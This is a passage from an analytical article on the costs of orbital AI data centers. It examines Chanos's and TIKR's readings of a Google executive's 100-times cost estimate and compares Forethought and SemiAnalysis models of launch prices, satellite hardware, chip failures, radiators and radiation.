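Investors who already doubted SpaceX's plans soon used Corio's estimate. By November 8, the short seller Jim Chanos had converted it to $5 trillion per gigawatt, and the stock-research site TIKR had calculated that an orbital data center might need a century to pay for itself. Both apply her upper figure of 100 times to the whole data center, including the chips. At the ratios in published cost estimates, payback would take three or four years, slightly less than the five years a satellite should last. An orbital data center would then be a marginal investment, and only while computing rents stay as high as they are now.

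### Chanos's $5 trillion

Chanos wrote on X that the gap between Corio's view and the estimates of SpaceX's managers and supporters "should give pause to anyone trying to model this business out", TechRadar reports. TechRadar doesn't include his calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, put SpaceX's capital spending on ground-based data centers at about $50 billion per gigawatt, and 100 times that is $5 trillion per gigawatt.

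This is the most extreme reading of the remark. Chips and servers make up about 72% of the up-front cost on the ground, so roughly $3.6 trillion of the total would pay for equipment that costs the same wherever it runs. If only the facility cost 100 times as much, a gigawatt in orbit would cost about $1.4 trillion. Chanos also applied the top of Corio's range to a gigawatt, which would require thousands of mass-produced satellites. Only spacecraft built one at a time are likely to cost that much.

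Other critics' figures are much lower. The energy research firm Wood Mackenzie estimates that a gigawatt in orbit would cost about $170 billion, or three times as much as on Earth, according to an article on the brokerage site Webull. The same article quotes the geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan, who says anyone raising money for the idea "thinks you're stupid". He expects the radiators alone to cost $250 billion, a twentieth of Chanos's figure, and to cover tens of square kilometers. That area is far too large if he meant a one-gigawatt site, which would need only about 1.2 square kilometers of two-sided radiator at 300 kelvin.

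Short sellers profit when share prices fall, and Chanos is known for betting against Enron and Wirecard. TechRadar doesn't report whether he has bet against SpaceX, but he argued in June that its valuation was hard to justify. He therefore has a reason to prefer the highest cost estimate, though his conclusion doesn't depend on it. SpaceX expects computing in orbit to become cheaper than computing on Earth, so even a threefold cost disadvantage should concern anyone modeling the business.

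### TIKR's payback calculation

TIKR began with a claim by Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's finance chief, that new computing capacity pays for itself in under a year at current rents. Payback time is

$$\text{payback in years} = \frac{\text{up-front cost}}{\text{yearly rent} - \text{yearly running costs}}.$$

If an orbital data center costs 100 times as much as one on the ground and earns the same income, recovering its cost would take up to 100 years. At 10 times the cost, it would take about a decade.

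Johnsen made the claim on an August 4 earnings call, according to the transcript published by SpaceX (2026), although TechRadar dates it to October. He was describing data centers on the ground. His example was $6.7 billion of new computing revenue over six months, starting in October, and SpaceX didn't expect to launch its first AI satellites until 2027. TIKR's calculation is therefore a thought experiment about renting out satellites at ground prices, and isn't evidence of what Johnsen expects data centers in orbit to earn.

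The thought experiment is reasonable, since customers have little reason to pay more for a chip because it is in space. But it needs to include a limit on the satellite's life. The table assumes that payback takes exactly one year on the ground and that rent stays steady for the five years SemiAnalysis and Google expect a satellite to last.

| Up-front cost in orbit against Earth | Payback | Share of the cost recovered in five years | Yearly return |
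|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 years | 167% | About 20% |
| 3.6 times | 3.6 years | 139% | About 12% |
| 5 times | 5 years | 100% | None |
| 10 times | 10 years | 50% | Loss |
| 29 times (only the facility costs 100 times more) | 29 years | 17% | Loss |
| 100 times | 100 years | 5% | Loss |

The first row is close to the up-front ratio in SemiAnalysis's example. Adding the company's allowances for spare chips and downtime raises the ratio to about 3.6. The 12% return would then be slightly below the 15% that SemiAnalysis thinks investors would want from such a risky project.

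TIKR is therefore right that orbital data centers would lose money at a tenth of Corio's upper estimate, and they would still lose money at anything above a twentieth of it. A payback period of a century is no more informative than one of ten years, because the satellite would have burned up long before either ended.

### Which costs the payback counts

The whole calculation depends on the claim of a one-year payback, which is very short for a data center. Bavto (2026), who covered the call for the data-center directory Baxtel, contrasts it with the 10 to 15 years over which owners of large rented data centers normally plan their returns. He points out that nobody on the call said whether the claim covers the power plant, cooling, land and financing, or only the chips.

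Whether a cost estimate includes chips can greatly change the payback period. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, an early draft of the filing put the cost of the company's first two Colossus II clusters, near Memphis, at $2.7 million per megawatt. At the rent Anthropic pays, SpaceX would recover that cost in about a month. But the $2.7 million can't include the chips, which cost about $32 million per megawatt in SemiAnalysis's example.

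Musk's forecast of $30 to $50 in annual revenue per watt points to a longer payback of 12 to 20 months on a cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, excluding running costs.

Google's contract with SpaceX suggests that Johnsen's claim could still be true when all costs are included. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune in July that Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 graphics processors. That comes to about $100,000 per chip per year, or $11.46 an hour. If each chip costs as much as a B300, the chip and its share of the facility would cost about $85,500, based on SemiAnalysis's figures. SpaceX would recover that in 10 or 11 months, after paying for electricity and upkeep.

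At $11.46 per chip-hour, even a satellite might be profitable. SemiAnalysis puts the levelized cost in orbit at $10.91 per chip-hour, including the 15% return, so the owner would be left with another 55 cents, compared with about $9 for the same chip on the ground. Anyone who can still build on the ground would do far better there, which is essentially Corio's advice.

### How long high rents might last

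Google's price is unusually high. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for roughly 325,000 chips, or about $5.27 per chip per hour. That is less than half of what SemiAnalysis's satellite costs to own and run. Anthropic's price is probably lower than Google's partly because Anthropic rents older chips.

Rents would also have to stay high for five years, but Google's contract lasts only 33 months. Val Zlatev, a hedge-fund manager who debated Chanos in June, said that rents for a given chip had been falling by 20% to 30% a year until last December. A shortage has since pushed them up by 40% to 50%, according to 鲍's *“大空头”查诺斯：当前AI产业链存在巨大“财务不匹配”*, a report from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If rents went back to falling by 25% a year, a satellite would earn only about three times its first year's rent over five years, so at a cost ratio of 3.6 the owner would never recover the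 money.

Musk told analysts in August that demand for computing was growing by 200% a year or more while the output of memory chips grew by about 20%, so prices should rise. That may hold for a few years, but SpaceX doesn't plan to launch AI satellites at significant scale until 2028. A satellite launched then would still need to earn good rents in 2033, around when SemiAnalysis expects the chip shortage to ease.

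Chanos's view of the rental business is much bleaker than Johnsen's. In the June debate, he said that companies with chips and a powered data center could expect pre-tax returns of only 5% to 8% a year, even during a shortage. He assumes that chips last ten years. With depreciation spread evenly over that period, the business would bring in cash worth 15% to 18% of its cost each year, so a ground site would pay for itself in about six years. In orbit, at three times the cost, payback would take 17 to 20 years, longer than the chips would last. If Chanos is right about rents, orbital data centers would lose money at almost any published cost ratio, including those far below Corio's.

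### Alphabet's stake in SpaceX

Corio's remark was awkward for Google because its parent company, Alphabet, owned 6.11% of SpaceX at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure that TechRadar cites. The percentage has probably fallen since, because SpaceX sold about $86 billion of new shares when it went public in June. Barchart reports that a later Alphabet filing valued the stake at about $94.1 billion. Alphabet couldn't sell any of it immediately, and restrictions on $14.1 billion of the shares last until late 2027.

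Google also depends on SpaceX for launches and computing. The two companies have reportedly discussed launching more of Google's satellites. *Google Parent Alphabet Secures Massive SpaceX Computing Deal* (Raghunath, 2026) reports that a Google Cloud spokesperson described the $920 million a month as payment for "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Google's Gemini products. TIKR, which published the article, advertises its own stock-valuation tool alongside its articles.

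Google's financial interest in SpaceX makes it harder to dismiss Corio's estimate as an attack on a rival. A 10% fall in SpaceX's share price would reduce the value of Alphabet's stake by more than $9 billion, and Google benefits if SpaceX makes launches cheap. But Google also competes with SpaceX in AI models and may compete with it in orbit. Because Google could gain or lose from SpaceX's success, its interests are a poor guide to whether Corio is right.

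SpaceX's current results depend on orbital computing even less than Google's do. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter and overtook Starlink's. Leases of computing capacity, all of it on the ground, contributed to this growth. Corio's estimate calls into question the part of SpaceX's roughly $1.8 trillion market value that rests on hopes for orbital data centers.

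### Replies from the industry

The press doesn't seem to have covered any detailed rebuttal of Corio's estimate from SpaceX or the start-ups that want to build orbital data centers, and Google doesn't seem to have clarified the figure. Someone may have replied in an interview or a post that few people noticed. The figure would also have been hard to rebut, because Corio gave no cost model to criticize and a company would have to publish its own costs to answer convincingly.

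Supporters of orbital data centers had already made their general position public. In *Greetings, Earthlings*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Starcloud's Philip Johnston predicts that space will become the main location for AI computing within a decade, as launch costs fall and costs on Earth rise. His prediction is compatible with orbital data centers costing many times more today. Jordi Visser of the research firm 22V went further in June, saying that building on land "might be at this point more complicated" than building in space, according to Liverance (2026), in *Good News For SpaceX Investors*. His comment was about complexity, though, and a simpler project can still cost several times as much.

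Skeptics have continued to make their own arguments since Corio's talk. On December 1, the technology podcaster Richard Campbell told Bronsdon in an interview that the numbers for orbital data centers "don't add up" (*Elon's Space Data Centers Don't Add Up. Space Power Does*, 2026). He accepts that a satellite can run AI models and that engineers can solve the cooling problem. His main objection is that laser links are fast for space but slow for computing.

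Campbell also expects the satellites to weigh 10 to 16 tons each, with radiators two to three times as heavy as the solar panels. If he means satellites of about 175 kilowatts, like SpaceX's AI1, that is 57 to 91 kilograms per kilowatt. At SemiAnalysis's price of about $3,100 per kilogram to build and launch, an orbital data center would cost roughly five to seven times as much up front as one on the ground. Even a skeptic's weights therefore give a ratio far below 100, though five to seven would make TIKR's payback period longer than the satellite's life.

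### Doubts from before the talk

The debate over orbital data centers had been going on all year when Corio gave the estimate. Months earlier, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had called the idea "ridiculous" under current conditions, according to TechRadar. OpenAI competes with SpaceX's AI business, so Altman had some interest in criticizing the idea.

Chanos had begun his own campaign in February. In a post quoted by Finviz, he asked whether all the data centers due to open on the ground in the next two or three years were now "terminal shorts", or bets against companies that would eventually be worthless, because he thought the case for orbit implied this. But a ground site that pays for itself in a few years can be a good investment even if something cheaper replaces it later. The same article gives the opposing view of the investor Gavin Baker, who argues that cooling is free in space and sunlight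 is 30% more intense. The sunlight figure is roughly right only in comparison with sunlight on the ground at noon on a clear day, and the radiators needed for cooling are expensive.

Chanos made his best argument later that month, when he wrote that electricity costs only 6% to 7% of what a chip earns in rent, so it can't be a good reason to move to orbit (Shaikh, 2026). The share is similar in SemiAnalysis's example, where electricity is about 8% of the cost of a chip-hour on the ground. This argument doesn't apply to companies that can't get power at any price. Chanos's answer to them was that energy is abundant and that regulation and infrastructure have to catch up. Corio said nearly the same thing eight months later.

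Chanos had also told his followers to ask promoters of space data centers for "actual cost figures/savings", according to Finviz's *Short Seller Jim Chanos Calls Elon Musk's Orbital Datacenter Goals*. That was a fair request, but his own $5 trillion figure, which he later derived from a single sentence at a conference, needs the same support.

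## Whether cheaper launches and longer lifetimes can close the gap

Cheaper launches would close much of the gap, but not all of it. Launch accounts for $1.6 million of the $4.1 million price of the orbital data center in SemiAnalysis's 2026 example. Even if SpaceX launched it for free, it would still cost about 1.8 times as much up front as the same chips on the ground. Closing the rest of the gap depends on how cheaply companies can build satellites and how long the chips in them keep working.

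The two most detailed forecasts disagree by about a decade. In May 2026 the research group Forethought predicted that orbital data centers would become competitive between 2029 and 2031 if SpaceX's Starship rocket stays on track. Nishball and colleagues expect cost parity around 2040. In their "Elon Musk" case, yearly construction on the ground peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades, and orbit gets close to parity by the early 2030s.

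Both dates are less certain than they look. Forethought got its estimate of three to five years partly by lengthening Musk's prediction of two and a half to three. It doesn't expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, although it thinks much of the computing capacity companies build later in the 2030s could go there. It also sets aside the possibility that AI transforms the economy first.

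Nishball and colleagues project that the cost ratio will fall from more than 4 in 2026 to about 1.3 by the early 2030s, then take most of another decade to reach 1. They describe both their cases as optimistic because both assume that chip factories expand faster than companies have announced. The Musk case also assumes that his planned Terafab will add about a million silicon wafers a month by 2040. The ratio reaches 1 sooner in this case partly because computing on the ground becomes more expensive, so a buyer might pay more for computing than in the slower case.

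### The launch prices that matter

Forethought starts with electricity. To supply one kilowatt around the clock for five years, a solar array like those on Starlink satellites would weigh 17.56 kilograms and cost about $1,198 to build. A good off-grid system on the ground, with solar panels, batteries and a gas turbine for backup, would cost $5,590. The two cost the same when the launch price, in dollars per kilogram, is

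$$\frac{5590 - 1198}{17.56} \approx 250.$$

At a launch price of $50 per kilogram, orbital solar power would cost $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour, less than any source on Earth today. Forethought puts the current launch price at about $1,500 per kilogram.

The $250 threshold favors orbit because it spreads the full cost of the ground system over only five years, though solar panels and turbines on the ground can easily last 15. If that cost were spread over 15 years at 10% interest, and the orbital array still lasted five, the threshold would drop to about $93. But a ground site that used only solar panels and batteries would need about $14,000 of batteries per kilowatt to get through long cloudy spells. With that site as the comparison, Forethought's method gives a threshold of nearly $1,100.

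Electricity is only about 8% of the cost of a chip-hour on the ground, so cheap power alone doesn't make a data center cheap. Forethought therefore also compares the cost of whole data centers, assuming that chips and servers cost $25.6 billion per gigawatt regardless of location. In this comparison, it spreads the cost of ground facilities over 20 years.

| Scenario | Five-year cost per gigawatt | Of which not chips and servers | Ratio to a grid-connected site |
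|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, grid connection | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion | 1 |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion | 0.98 |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion | 1.13 |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion | 1.28 |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion | 0.93 |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion | 0.81 |

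So the whole data center reaches parity at launch prices of around $100 per kilogram, not $250. In addition to cheaper launches, the $100 scenario assumes that engineers cut weight by 17% compared with ground equipment, and the $50 scenario assumes they cut it by 54%.

### How far Starship has come

Forethought assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build, with $60 million for the booster that lifts the rocket off the pad and $30 million for the upper stage that reaches orbit. The launch cost per kilogram then depends mostly on how many times SpaceX can fly each part.

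| Flights per booster | Flights per upper stage | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $95 million | 200 tons | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $41 million | 180 tons | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $14 million | 150 tons | $93 |
| 25 | 25 | $7.6 million | 150 tons | $51 |
| 100 | 100 | $2.9 million | 150 tons | $19 |

SpaceX could get below $250 by reusing only the booster, but to reach $100 it would have to fly each upper stage about ten times. If a flight carried only the 100 tons that SpaceX's finance chief has mentioned, ten uses would bring the cost down only to $140. These figures are SpaceX's costs, not the prices it charges.

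Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28 and released its first working Starlink satellites, despite losing one engine on each stage (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). On November 14, an upper stage returned to Texas after 22.5 hours in space, and the launch tower caught it with mechanical arms. CBS News' *SpaceX pulls off dramatic midair catch of Starship rocket after fiery plunge* (2026) describes this as the first recovery of a Starship from orbit.

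The booster from the same flight came down in the Gulf of Mexico after an alarm in its fuel system. SpaceX was still looking for the cause when *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (Boyle, 2026) was published. SpaceX had earlier caught three boosters of the original version and reflown two of them. It hasn't yet recovered a booster of the current version, according to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026).

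No Starship upper stage has flown twice. The one SpaceX caught will become a museum piece (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'*), though Musk says it "could fly again" (Ingrassia, 2026, *Qué hará Elon Musk con el cohete reutilizable Starship tras su regreso*). The next flight, which SpaceX hopes to make this month, will use two new vehicles (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*). Nobody outside SpaceX can therefore say how much repair the heat shield needs between flights, and Musk has called a reusable heat shield the "biggest remaining problem". If each upper stage needs weeks of work, the $5 million or less per flight that Forethought allows for operations and repairs is too low.

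The physicist Varma points out in *Musk's Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore's Law Stays Slow* that SpaceX publishes no price per kilogram for Starship. The quoted figures of $100 to $300 are projections. Customers can already buy a Falcon 9 launch, which Nishball and colleagues put at $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram in June and Varma at about $2,700.

The number of launches is a separate problem. SpaceX has flown Starship four times this year, and Musk wants 10,000 launches a year by 2030, more than one an hour (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*). In May, Forethought reported that federal approvals capped Starship at 145 launches a year from its existing sites, enough to carry about half a gigawatt of computing. It thinks the cap would have to rise at least 35-fold for orbital computing to matter.

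Forethought describes a slow path and a fast one. On the slow path, SpaceX masters rapid reuse in mid-2030 and has 18 Starships by 2031. Each flies every six days, for a combined total of about 1,095 launches a year, which put 4 GW in orbit. On the fast path, rapid reuse arrives in 2027, launches pass 10,000 a year soon afterward, and 100 GW is running in orbit by the end of 2030. SpaceX has met the fast path's first condition by deploying its new Starlink satellites from Starship in 2026. But 10,000 launches a year is about 60 times the Falcon 9's total in 2025, its best year up to then, and Starship is still in testing. An outcome much closer to the slow path seems more likely.

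### The price of the satellite

The two studies' satellites weigh about the same per kilowatt, but their estimated building costs per kilogram differ. Forethought's radiators weigh 2.8 kilograms per kilowatt and make up 8% of the satellite's weight in its $100 scenario, which implies a total of about 35 kilograms per kilowatt. SemiAnalysis's satellite works out to about 33, and Varma gets 30.

| | Satellite mass per kilowatt | Launch per gigawatt | Satellite hardware per gigawatt |
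|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, launch at $250/kg | 44 kg | $11 billion | At most $12 billion |
| Forethought, launch at $100/kg | 35 kg | $3.5 billion | At most $6 billion |
| Nishball and colleagues, 2026 | 33 kg | $52 billion | $49 billion |

The hardware figures leave out chips and servers. Forethought's figures are upper limits because the same money also has to pay for spare satellites. Forethought describes a mature industry and SemiAnalysis describes today's, so the studies don't strictly contradict each other. But for Forethought's $100 scenario to come true, satellite hardware would have to cost at most one-eighth of what SemiAnalysis estimates it costs now.

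A critic of Forethought's study reads it as allowing about $4 billion per gigawatt, or $4 per watt, for everything on the satellite except its chips, solar panels and radiators. That money has to cover thrusters, steering, laser links, batteries, a frame, assembly and testing. The critic believes competing suppliers charge about a hundred times as much today.

A hundred times $4 is $400 per watt, about eight times SemiAnalysis's price for the complete satellite without chips. That might be right for spacecraft built in small numbers, but it's a poor guide to the cost of satellites made by the thousand. The critic is still right that Forethought's allowance is very low. At 35 kilograms per kilowatt, its $6 billion comes to at most about $170 per kilogram, while SemiAnalysis's satellite costs about $1,500 per kilogram. A mass-market car costs roughly $20 per kilogram and an airliner more than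 $1,000. Varma, who is fairly sympathetic to Musk, writes that nobody has ever built satellite hardware for $100 a kilogram.

If satellite prices fell by 20% with each doubling of total output, the rate Google's researchers found for SpaceX's launches, an eightfold drop through mass production would take a little over nine doublings, or about 640 times the initial output. If SemiAnalysis's price applies to the first hundred satellites of its size, the industry would need to build about 2 GW of them. SpaceX could conceivably do that in a few years, but it would pay far more than the ground price for most of those satellites. The 20% rate might also be too optimistic, because other industries already make solar cells and batteries in huge volumes.

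### Spare chips

Even a free satellite on a free rocket wouldn't reach parity on SemiAnalysis's 2026 assumptions. The chips alone cost $2.00 an hour in orbit, because investors want a 15% return. After allowing for 20% spares and 5% downtime, that becomes

$$\frac{2.00 \times 1.20}{0.95} \approx 2.53$$

dollars per chip-hour, slightly more than the $2.49 that the entire data center costs on the ground. No launch price can fix this. Nishball and colleagues get to parity by assuming that engineers largely solve the radiation and reliability problems by about 2040, and that investors come to accept the same 10.3% return as on the ground within about ten years.

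Forethought instead assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, based on a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia chips in which Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Counting all 419 would give a rate of about 17% a year, so the 9% presumably includes only faults in the chips and their memory. After five years, 62% of the chips ($0.91^5$) would still work. Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of launch and supporting hardware, but adds nothing for the chips, because the owner of a ground site has to buy replacements too.

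The 38% is a rough allowance. A fleet that loses 9% a year averages about 80% of its original capacity over five years, so 25% more hardware would make up for the lost computing. An owner who promised customers full capacity on the last day would need 60% more hardware.

SemiAnalysis's 20% spares would last five years only if no more than about 3.6% of chips failed each year. That is near the bottom of the 3% to 6% range SemiAnalysis reports for faults on Earth that need a technician. At Meta's 9% a year, the spares would run out in just under two years. Meta's figure may be too high for this purpose, since a restart fixes some faults that interrupt a training run. But both studies use failure rates from the ground, where chips don't go through a launch. A convincing answer will probably need data from hundreds of chips in orbit for several years.

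### Satellites that last ten years

A satellite that lasts twice as long can cost considerably more and still compete. Suppose chips become as reliable in orbit as on the ground, investors accept the same return, and the cost of ground control falls from 36 cents to 15 cents per chip-hour, as Nishball and colleagues project for the mid-2030s. If the ground site's costs stayed the same, the orbital owner could spend 42 cents per chip-hour on the satellite and its launch. That would cover an upfront cost of about $7,500 per kilowatt if the satellite lasted five years, or about $12,000 if it lasted ten. In SemiAnalysis's example, the satellite and launch cost about $102,000 per kilowatt today.

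With launch at $100 per kilogram, the hardware could cost at most about $130 per kilogram for a five-year satellite, or $260 for a ten-year one, to match a ground facility. A longer life helps, but the satellites would still have to be extremely cheap. Doubling the cost of building the ground facility would help about as much, raising the cost limit for a five-year satellite from $7,500 to about $14,000 per kilowatt. This is why SemiAnalysis's Musk case gets close to parity much earlier.

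Nishball and colleagues assume that from 2032, satellites will last ten years because robots will service them in orbit. Without robots, only 39% of a satellite's chips would still work after ten years at Forethought's failure rate. Cheap silicon solar cells also lose about 8% of their output a year in orbit, so Forethought assumes a satellite launches with 1.5 times the panels it needs at first. To last ten years, it would need 2.3 times. More durable cells exist, but they cost $50 to $100 per watt, against 20 to 50 cents for silicon.

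Chips become outdated even if they still work. Varma assumes that the computing new chips do per watt doubles every three years. A nine-year-old satellite would then do an eighth of the work that new chips could do with the same panels and radiators. Even if a robot replaced the chips, each replacement would require launching about 13 tons of new computing equipment per megawatt.

Varma calculates how often to replace the chips in orbit, weighing the price of extra launches against the waste of using expensive panels to power obsolete chips. He finds that the best interval is nine to ten years, compared with the roughly three years he assumes for the newest chips on the ground. He thinks there is a real case for orbital data centers at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, but almost none at $300. He concludes that Musk is mainly betting that chips will improve slowly.

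His calculation leaves out the price of the chips, which at about $32 million per megawatt is far more than the $3 million it would cost to launch a whole satellite at $100 per kilogram. Because the chips are so expensive, owners on the ground would replace them less often than he assumes, which would shrink orbit's disadvantage. Still, they can replace chips at any time and sell the old ones.

### How big the radiators have to be

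Cooling gets the most attention from critics, but the forecasts depend on it much less than on the cost of satellites or chip failures. The fourth-power law gives the heat a radiator emits, but an accurate estimate also has to subtract what it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. For a flat panel that radiates from both sides, the net heat it sheds per square meter is

$$P = 2\varepsilon\sigma T^4 - \alpha S - 2F\left(\alpha a S + \varepsilon\sigma T_E^4\right).$$

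The first term is the heat the panel gives off. The second is direct sunlight, where $S$ is 1,366 watts per square meter and $\alpha$ is the share a white coating absorbs, about 9%. The last term is light from the Earth, which includes both reflected sunlight and infrared from the surface and atmosphere. Here $a$ is the share of sunlight the Earth reflects, 30%, and $T_E$ is the Earth's effective temperature, 253 kelvin. $F$, about 0.25, describes how much of each side's view the Earth fills.

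Readers caught two mistakes in Forethought's original estimate of the heat a panel absorbs from the Earth. The panel's coating absorbs about 92% of the Earth's infrared light, because a surface absorbs infrared about as well as it emits it, but Forethought used 9%, the figure for sunlight. It also counted the Earth's heat on only one side of the panel, though both sides face the Earth at an angle. For a panel at 20°C, the corrections raise the heat absorbed from 137 to 248 watts per square meter and lower the net heat shed from 633 to 522.

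One megawatt of computing would then need about 1,900 square meters of panel instead of 1,600. At 40°C it would need about 1,300. SpaceX's planned 175-kilowatt satellite would need about 290 square meters of radiator at 300 kelvin if absorbed heat is included, compared with 210 under the simple formula.

The error adds only about 1% to the total cost, because radiators make up 4.5% of that total in Forethought's $250 scenario and the error adds 21% more of them. Even if engineers couldn't improve on the space station's 1990s radiator design, the extra weight would add a little over $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, and $1.7 billion at $50.

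Varma reaches a similar conclusion with hotter, heavier panels. At 75°C, a megawatt needs about 670 square meters of radiator weighing 3.3 tons, a ninth of the satellite's mass. He ignores the absorbed heat, and the chips would have to run at around 100°C. Forethought notes that today's chips slow down at about 85°C, so 40°C to 60°C is a more realistic limit for the coolant.

Forethought goes too far in suggesting that cooling could be cheaper in orbit than on Earth. It puts ground cooling at about $3 billion per gigawatt, but one critic cites an estimate of about a quarter of that. Leaking pumps or panels that fail to unfold could also make a satellite useless.

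### Radiation and crowded orbits

Google's beam tests suggest that shielded chips can survive five years at the altitudes it is considering, but the radiation dose rises quickly higher up. Forethought estimates a dose of about 150 rad a year at 550 kilometers behind 10 millimeters of aluminum, and 1,000 to 2,000 rad a year at 800 kilometers. The memory in Google's chip began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, so at 800 kilometers these problems could start within one or two years.

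Lower orbits have limited room. The FCC has approved SpaceX's satellites for altitudes up to 1,002 kilometers, and a fleet of hundreds of thousands would probably have to use much of that range. More shielding would reduce radiation damage. Forethought estimates that a 20-millimeter shell would cost about $200,000 to launch at $500 per kilogram. That is affordable for a satellite with $9 million worth of chips, but Forethought's forecast doesn't include any loss of chips to radiation, and a fleet in higher orbits would need either thicker shielding or more spares.

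### Running models and training them

Even if orbital data centers become cheap enough, they still have to be suitable for the computing people need. Training a large model requires faster links than satellites normally have, so Google wants to fly its satellites close together. Starcloud would instead dock modules of about 40 megawatts each to a central spine, so that cables could connect the chips. This avoids the slow links but requires assembly in orbit on a scale nobody has tried. Forethought also considers Starcloud's published cost estimates too optimistic.

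Running a finished model is much easier, because each request is independent. SpaceX's planned satellite carries a rack of 72 chips, enough to run many large models without using other satellites. Delay is a modest problem. A satellite stays in view of a ground station for only five to seven minutes per pass, so requests often have to travel between satellites. Nishball and colleagues estimate that this can add 30 to 80 milliseconds each way, which someone chatting with an AI model would barely notice.

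Forethought therefore expects early orbital data centers to run models, while the largest training runs stay on the ground. This limits the market for orbital data centers more than it raises their cost, and the market for running models is already large. But a company that also trains models would have to keep building data centers on Earth even after orbit became cheaper. It could then use its older training chips to run models on Earth, in buildings it had already paid for.
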